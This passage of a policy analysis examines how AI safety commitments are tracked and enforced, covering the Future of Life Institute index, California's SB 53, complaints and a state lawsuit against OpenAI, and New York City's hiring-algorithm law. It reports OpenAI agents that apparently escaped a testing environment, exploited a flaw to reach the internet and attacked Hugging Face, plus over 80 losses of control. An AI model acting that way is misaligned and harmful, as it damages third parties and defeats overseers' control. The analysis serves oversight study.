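The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to grading what companies do. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

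Some evidence doesn't depend on what companies choose to reveal, such as safety tests that outsiders run on the models, lawsuits, press investigations and the treatment of whistleblowers. This evidence can expose a gap between policy and practice that a study of documents would miss. For example, the graders thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

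The institute also sends companies a 35-question survey. In its response, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which would have been hard to discover from its published framework.

Other indicators give companies credit for promises or cooperation instead of conduct, such as signing the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice, or answering the institute's own survey. Each expert chooses how to weigh the indicators within an area. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often they agreed, which is possible for the White House study. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are true. It also acknowledges difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

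xAI's result illustrates the difficulty. The company fell from fourth place to seventh in the same edition in which it failed to answer the survey, for the first time since the index began. Part of the fall is surely about conduct, because the graders cited reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But this edition also added an indicator for such incidents and another for military work. A lower grade could come from worse behaviour, fewer answers or new questions, and the published score combines all of these.

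| Tracker | What earns a good result | Main evidence | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | A published framework that mentions certain elements | Text of the frameworks | 12 companies, December 2025 |
| The Midas Project | A framework published on time that covers what the company promised | Mostly the text of the frameworks | Best grade B-, six Fs, February 2025 |
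| Wang and colleagues | A public document showing that the company follows a practice | Companies' own publications | Average 53%, end of 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' approval of policies, practices and outcomes | Public documents, press, outside tests and a survey | Best grade C+, three Fs, July 2026 |

### Publicity as a form of monitoring

People who run trackers have a good answer to much of this. The White House commitments were supposed to earn the public's trust, and a practice that nobody outside the company knows about can't do that. Wang and colleagues admit that companies promised disclosure in only one of the eight commitments, but argue that it is fair to judge such prominent public promises by public evidence. The 17% figure is a reasonable measure of how much assurance the public has that companies protect their weights, but it is wrong to quote it as the share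 of companies that do.

Trackers may also do some enforcement themselves. The Future of Life Institute states that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In terms of the deterrence condition, a tracker raises the chance that someone notices a breach, and bad publicity is the sanction. Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. A 2024 study by Kogen, based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners information they could use. In that case, the campaigners applied the pressure, using the index's scores.

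A tracker that scores disclosed practice mainly encourages companies to disclose more. A company that already follows a practice without disclosing it can earn the point by publishing a web page, while one that doesn't follow it must first change how it works. The first company can raise its score more easily, so scores will probably rise before conduct improves.

The evidence so far fits this. Developers disclosed more when the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored them in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a decline in 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it "a win for transparency" that five companies, more than ever before, had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Five companies answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Companies that expect a bad grade may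 prefer to stop responding.

It is hard to find good evidence that a poor grade changed a company's conduct and not just its documents. In one possible case, the Midas Project listed xAI in February 2025 among the companies that had fallen short, and in August xAI replaced its mostly placeholder framework with a proper one. Six months is a plausible time for xAI to have responded to the criticism, but it had already promised at Seoul to write a framework, and European and Californian rules were on the way. The new framework also set a limit on dishonesty, which didn't stop xAI from releasing Grok Code Fast 1 a week later.

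Public grading also didn't stop the leading companies from loosening their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Grading might have slowed them down, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

Meta's rise in the 2026 index shows why grades are an imperfect measure of progress. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, partly because its new framework describes risks in more detail. In the same framework, Meta dropped its rule against releasing models above its "high" risk threshold. The graders criticised Meta for retreating on its promise to pause, but its overall grade still went up.

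## California's frontier AI law: alleged breaches, gaps in scope and a lawsuit

A tracker can embarrass a company that ignores its own safety framework, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine the company, because SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking that duty. The state also sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws that aren't specific to AI.

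### What the law requires

SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers". *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. Operations used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold.

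This definition depends on how much computing went into a model, not on what the model can do. A company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the law, and outsiders can't easily count the operations used in training. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify them.

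A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't say where thresholds should lie or how strong safeguards should be. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach". But the developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

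With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years, so a later investigator could compare it with the public version.

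Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Companies carry out most of what their frameworks promise out of public view, so the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal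 reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who finds a problem but doesn't work on these risks is protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a misleading statement about their risks or compliance, fail to report an incident or don't follow their framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including reporting incidents, but the act sets no fine for them. In the notation used earlier, S is zero for those companies under the act, so closer monitoring under it would not increase the expected legal penalty for a breach.

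### When the aim is evidence

The legislature wanted information as well as safer conduct. Its findings call for "timely and accurate information" from developers, and describe incident reports as a way for the government to monitor and respond to new dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI changes so fast that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can check their claims.

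So far, Y has stood for a company's safety conduct, such as the share of its models that it tests. A law that aims to produce evidence has another outcome, how much the government knows, which changes what it would mean for the law to be ineffective.

Suppose a developer already tests every model thoroughly but tells nobody, and under SB 53 it starts to publish summaries. The law hasn't changed its testing, but officials now know about it, which was the law's purpose. If the developer had already been publishing everything in its model cards, the law would have changed neither its testing nor what officials knew. An evaluator who reports that companies "changed nothing" therefore has to say whether that includes what they disclose. But the law's findings also cover conduct, with the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

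Outsiders can't yet judge how much the state has learned, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Even then, a count of zero incidents could mean that nothing happened, that companies didn't report what happened, or that what happened didn't meet the law's definition of an incident.

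### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. It accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that, on critics' reading, the company's Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that this omission, which would have been a broken promise in 2025, now violated the law.

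OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, which said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods.

Even on that reading, OpenAI had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An investigator who accepted OpenAI's interpretation would therefore still have had to examine the company's assessment of its own model.

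The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. That seems fair, since SB 53 lets a company revise its framework at any time. OpenAI instead put its interpretation in a report about a single model. A duty to comply does little to constrain a company that can decide what the duty means once compliance becomes burdensome.

A judge might not let a company benefit from vague wording in its safety framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and they might treat safety frameworks the same way. The statute also gives prosecutors some help. It excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself.

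More monitoring wouldn't have settled the February dispute, because the main fault lies in the text, where a table can be read in two ways. Inspectors with full access to OpenAI would have found the same model and safeguards, but that wouldn't have shown which reading is correct. They could have tested the model's autonomy independently, which would have mattered if OpenAI's reading is right.

### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

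In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, its Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes it as the policy document that SB 53 requires. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

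OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying reports gave a tier in any category. On 14 September Fortune published the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

It is easy to check whether a report contains a tier. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. In its defence, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On that view, the tiers restate for regulators the ratings that OpenAI already publishes under other names.

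The translation works fairly well for hacking, where OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical". It fails for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so there is no rating to translate. OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated that danger at Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, including their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it probably left out required results, and if it assigned none, it didn't follow its framework. Its best remaining argument is that the published ratings contain the same information in substance, but that argument is weak for any category the ratings leave out.

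The potential fine depends on how a court counts violations. Three releases each lacked tiers for four categories, so 12 tiers are missing. The maximum fine is $3 million if each release is one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier is. Even $12 million is only 2.4% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, and OpenAI earns far more than that. Adding a tier to a report costs almost nothing, so a small expected fine should be enough to get the company to do it. But assigning an honest tier for loss of control might oblige the company to add safeguards or slow its research, which could cost far more than $12 million.

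The September complaint looks like a case of an unenforced duty. The law requires something specific and new, and anyone can check compliance from a public document. A small nonprofit did so and made its case public 11 days after Astra's release, so detection of this kind of breach seems to work. But outsiders can't see any official follow-up, with a demand for an explanation and then a penalty.

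We can be confident in this diagnosis only if we know that OpenAI would publish tiers under pressure. Its reports on later models are an easy way to test this. If they start to include tiers while the framework stays the same, publicity or the fear of a fine probably had some effect. If OpenAI deletes the tiers from the framework, the case will look more like xAI's honesty limit, which xAI dropped after one of its models exceeded it.

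Press coverage of these complaints and of the November lawsuit mentions no enforcement action under SB 53, though there may have been one. When Nolan asked in February, the Attorney General's office said that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the office investigated and found no breach or never investigated at all.

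### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the reporting duty

In the July 2026 intrusion, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days and took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to the state's account as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion, though many people would expect an AI safety law to cover this kind of event. A company only has to report an event that fits one of four definitions.

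| What counts as a critical safety incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Nothing reported on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
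| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the last definition has a real chance of applying. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet isn't obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. OpenAI could also argue that this happened during a test of hacking ability. A prosecutor could answer that the test was supposed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it, but would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have reported the intrusion voluntarily, but outsiders wouldn't know because the reports are confidential.

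Because the reporting rule requires injury, a developer would have no duty to report a theft of weights if the thieves used them to cause $900 million in damage and hurt nobody. But the whistleblower part of the same act uses a broader definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause loss of property.

This is a failure of scope. A company that doesn't report an event outside the definition breaks no rule, so more inspectors or larger fines wouldn't help. The legislature would have to change the definition, for instance to include any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. *Trust but Verify* likewise argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

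OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in August. In September, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, it proposed national and international systems of incident reporting. The company could have published every loss of control without waiting for a legislature, but it may have wanted a rule that would also bind its rivals. That would be reasonable if being the only company to disclose incidents just makes it look worse than the others.

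Despite this gap in scope, SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must address risks from internal use. Headwaters Wire reports that the state alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework. If that document counts as a framework under SB 53, and if the allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken the law before the agents escaped, even though it had no duty to report the escape. In that case, the law could have failed in two ways that summer, because it didn't cover the escape and nobody was checking whether OpenAI followed its framework.

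### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Its caption doesn't cite SB 53. The complaint rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares.

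Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

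No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI doesn't deny that the July intrusion happened and has described it as a "warning shot" for the industry. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's spokesperson, who said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state disputes that the company has engaged constructively, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted letters.

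OpenAI's reply is more relevant to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim. If every lab's agents sometimes escape, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its peers. But even if the problem is common, that doesn't make it accurate to tell customers it is under control.

We can only speculate about why Bonta didn't use SB 53, but one plausible reason is the remedy. SB 53 provides for a capped fine, while under the older laws the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. The older laws also don't require the state to show that an event meets SB 53's definitions.

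On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. This is the sort of change one would expect if scrutiny affects conduct, but OpenAI must have begun arranging it before the suit, since recruiting four evaluators takes more than a day. The company may have been responding to the investigation that Bonta's office had announced in September, or to the July intrusion itself.

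### Twenty-seven of more than eighty

The complaint contains an unusual kind of evidence, a count of incidents that a company told investigators about, which can be set beside the number it made public. The state says OpenAI "recently admitted" that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. (Mills reports that OpenAI disclosed none of them, but that can't be right, since it announced the Hugging Face intrusion itself.)

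If both figures are correct, OpenAI disclosed at most 27 of 80 incidents, or about 34%, and at least 53 stayed private. The real share could be lower, because the 80 include only the losses of control that OpenAI knew about, and it discovered the most serious one only after the victim called. If it noticed only half of them, there were about 160 and the public heard of 17%. A company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, so self-reporting depends on the company's own monitoring.

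The ratio may overstate how much the public doesn't know. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and one public announcement may cover several. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. If OpenAI published the 27 worst, the public knows about most of the danger despite knowing about only a third of the events. The state says the company refused to give it details of the rest, so for now investigators can't check this.

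The gap also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a disclosure rule, since SB 53 required the company to report the unpublished incidents only if they met the law's narrow definitions. The ratio is better understood as a rough measure of how much one company reveals about its failures when no law requires it to.

Published incident counts are hard to rely on because they depend on how much a company discloses. If OpenAI had 80 losses of control every year and disclosed a third of them in one year and two-thirds in the next, the public count would rise from about 27 to about 53. A tracker that scored companies on incidents would rate OpenAI as twice as dangerous in the second year, when it had only disclosed a larger share of its incidents.

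The larger figure came from an official investigation. Xinhua dates the subpoena to 30 September, and the state sued less than seven weeks later. This is a small piece of evidence that legal powers can add to monitoring, although the state still got far less than it asked for.

### How deception law reaches a voluntary promise

No law required OpenAI to promise the public that it would watch its agents closely. The state argues that once the company made such claims, it had a duty not to mislead people. To win on this ground, the state must show what OpenAI told the public, that its practice was different, and that the difference was likely to deceive. It doesn't need a statute that requires monitoring, because the violation is the gap between the company's claims and its conduct. Scholars of organisations describe something close to this as decoupling of policy from practice.

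The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has long used federal law in much the same way against companies that break their own privacy policies. Every state also has a consumer-protection law, whether or not the state regulates AI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes an August letter in which 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

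Voluntary commitments therefore carry more legal risk than their wording suggests. A company that signed the 2023 White House commitments might face a suit of this kind if it told customers it limited access to its model weights when every employee could copy them. SB 53 similarly forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

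Deception law also makes trackers a little more trustworthy, because companies risk a lawsuit if they claim practices they don't have.

Enforcement against deception works only for claims specific enough to be false. A court can compare "We monitor every training run" with the company's logs, but it has no similar way to check a commitment to "advance safety research". A sincere promise is also harder to attack than a false statement about the present, because a company can honestly change its plans. Like SB 53's fines, strict enforcement against deception gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording.

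The size of the sanction is also uncertain. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who received a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. A court order requiring OpenAI to slow down or redesign its testing might cost the company more than a modest fine.

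The case could best help tell ineffective commitments from unenforced ones by bringing out internal documents. If it reaches the stage where each side must hand over its records, the state may obtain OpenAI's monitoring plans, budgets and staff messages about the framework. Those could show whether people at the company treated its promises as a constraint they sometimes failed to meet, or as text that had little to do with their work. An early settlement might keep all these records private.

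## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and the audit of its enforcer

Outsiders can't yet judge how well California enforces SB 53. They know much more about New York City's Local Law 144, an older disclosure mandate for software that employers use to choose among job applicants. Researchers have counted the employers that visibly comply, and state auditors have checked the work of the city agency that enforces the law. The law is unrelated to catastrophic risk, but it is a rare case in which outsiders have examined both the companies and the enforcer.

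### What employers must do

The city enacted the law in late 2021 and assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mostly handles matters such as deceptive sales practices and delivery workers' pay. After two rounds of public comment and two delays, the department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

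DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains how auditors calculate the "impact ratio". For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the share of applicants whom the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply fully. The idea is that applicants will avoid biased tools, so employers and software vendors will want fairer ones.

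The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the text on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's penalty schedule, which American Legal Publishing reproduces, starts at $375.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It notes that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more, and that a published audit may supply the evidence for one. In the deterrence condition, this legal risk is part of c, the cost of complying. An employer that suspects its tool is biased could therefore have a good financial reason to publish nothing, even if the audit is cheap.

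### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The law lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered, so the researchers don't conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking it. Under the city's rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

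Suppose one employer gives a software score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and references 33% each. The score weighs more than any other factor, so the law applies. Another employer uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50% each. The score counts for more here, but it doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule other judgments. Neither employer has to disclose how it weighs the score, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision about whether its tool is covered.

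They call the result *null compliance*. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is complying with the law or breaking it. In the White House scores, a company's silence left it unclear whether the company had kept its promise, and here it is also unclear whether the employer had any duty under the law.

The compliance rate depends on a number that nobody has:

compliance rate = 18 / (391 × share of employers the law covers)

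The rate would be 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, 23% if it covered a fifth of them, and 92% if it covered one in twenty. Surveys suggest that AI is common in hiring, but they don't measure whether a score outweighs every other criterion.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. They call for very different responses.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a breach? | What would help |
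|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | Nothing needs to change |
| The employer uses a tool but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered | Publicity, then inspection |
| The employer has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong | Inspection if it is wrong; a new definition if it is right |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool | Time, or a deadline that someone enforces |
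| The employer has an audit but hides it to limit legal risk | Yes | Inspection, and perhaps larger fines |
| The employer notifies applicants by email or post | Not as regards the notice | A public register |
| The employer posted the documents where few would look | Arguably, since the rule requires "clear and conspicuous" posting | Inspection or a public register |

An employer that stopped using its tool because of the law would also post nothing. Some employers may have done this. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers' caution in its headline and reports that only 25 companies had posted audits by then, two of which had since taken them down. A count of posted audits would not distinguish an employer that gave up a biased tool from one that kept it and hid the results.

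### What the published audits show

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could verify its data.

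The team found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because much of that software may only store applications, and the city's definition leaves out many tools that do more.

Published audits can also make the tools look better than they are. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing them, so the sample probably leaves out some of the worst tools.

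Missing data adds to the doubt. In the city rule's own worked example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were rejected Black applicants and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues tested real audits and found that missing data could often hide a violation of that rule.

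Auditors had seen some of these weaknesses. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. Gerchick and colleagues, summarizing that study, report that auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that dishonest employers could exploit the law's room for interpretation, for instance by choosing flattering data. Groves and colleagues also read the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool. According to the department's notice, its second draft changed that definition "to ensure greater focus", although the final version widened what counts as machine learning.

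### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at the department and two other city agencies, read the department's policies, and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the results were posted.

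This comparison is unusually informative because both reviewers looked at the same companies under the same rule. If all 17 were real violations, and the department's one finding was among them, the department caught about 6% of them. An employer with a 6% chance of paying the theoretical maximum penalty for a year would expect to lose about $32,000. The chance is probably much lower for an employer that posts nothing, because the department drew its 32 companies from lists of those that had posted an audit.

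The 17 violations are only potential, and several may belong to one company, so they don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Competent readers can also disagree about a vague text, and it is easier to dispute whether an audit's method was adequate than whether a web page exists. But the department's procedures were weak enough to explain much of the gap. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

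The complaint system barely worked either. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from a vendor of compliance documents, reports two complaints in the two years and says that three of 12 test calls reached the department. Staff told one of the test callers to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Misrouted calls can't be the main reason for so few complaints, though. Even if the helpline also lost three-quarters of real complaints, the two that arrived would mean people made only about eight, in a city with millions of workers. A more likely reason is that rejected applicants don't know software was involved in the decision. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser", because all they get is a rejection or silence.

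Before the audit came out, the department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because, under null compliance, nobody would have such evidence without inspecting employers. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to complain, track complaints, consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study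 why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. They report that it also declined to investigate fully the 17 potential violations the auditors had found, so nobody has settled how many were real.

### One law with two faults

The law is unenforced when an employer whose tool is plainly covered posts nothing. The duty is specific and an inspector could check it, but hardly anyone did. If the tool falls just outside the definition, the law is ineffective because it requires nothing of the employer. The two cases look the same online because neither employer has posted anything.

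Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 employers use hiring software, the law's definition covers 60 of them, and 20 of those publish audits. If the city inspected all 200 and fined every breach heavily enough, all 60 would publish audits. The other 140 could show the inspector that the way they weigh the score puts them outside the definition, and they would not have to publish audits unless the definition changed.

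The total might not even reach 60. An employer can escape this law by changing its hiring process so that the software score no longer outweighs everything else, much as an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework. If recruiters do rely less on the software, the law has changed hiring, perhaps for the better. If the employer changes only its written description of the process, an inspector who reads only documents will miss the breach.

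It is less clear why the department waited for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, which would be a defect in the text. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it, which would be a failure of monitoring. The auditors seem to have the better case, because the department didn't need a complaint to review the 32 companies, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients. But reading documents that employers have published is much easier than getting an unwilling employer to reveal how it weighs a score.

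Other places have worded their laws differently. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. That should include the employer that gives the software's score 50% of the weight. However, the law requires only notices, not bias audits, and employers will still have to judge what is substantial. Illinois has prohibited AI uses with a discriminatory effect, whether or not the employer audits the tool.

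### What a repeat count would show

Someone could repeat both counts after the city carries out its reforms. The city's choice of employers to inspect would determine whether the results separate the two faults.

| What someone counts again | If the main fault is weak monitoring | If the main fault is the employer's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that the city misses in published audits | Falls | Falls too, because these employers already accept that the law covers them |
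| Employers with a published audit, if the city reviews only published audits | Little change, or a fall | Little change, or a fall |
| Employers with a published audit, if the city also inspects silent employers | Rises | Little change |
| What inspectors find at silent employers | Covered tools without an audit | Tools in use that the definition leaves out |

The reforms the city accepted mostly concern complaints and published audits. They should narrow the gap between 1 and 17 whichever diagnosis is right, so a narrower gap would be good news about the department but wouldn't help tell the two faults apart. That requires searching for violations among employers that have published nothing and drawn no complaints, and the city declined to set up a process for doing so.

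Stricter review of published audits could reduce their number. An employer that posts an audit risks criticism and fines if the audit is poor, while one that posts nothing is safe unless somebody complains, which happened about once a year. A fall in the number of published audits would then show that the city was checking only the employers that had come forward, though it might be mistaken for worsening compliance or a failure of the reforms.

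A better design would be to subpoena a random sample of large employers, whether or not they had posted anything, and ask each which hiring tools it used and how it weighed them. Even a sample of 100 would give a rough estimate of the share that the law covers, which is the number missing from the compliance rate calculation.

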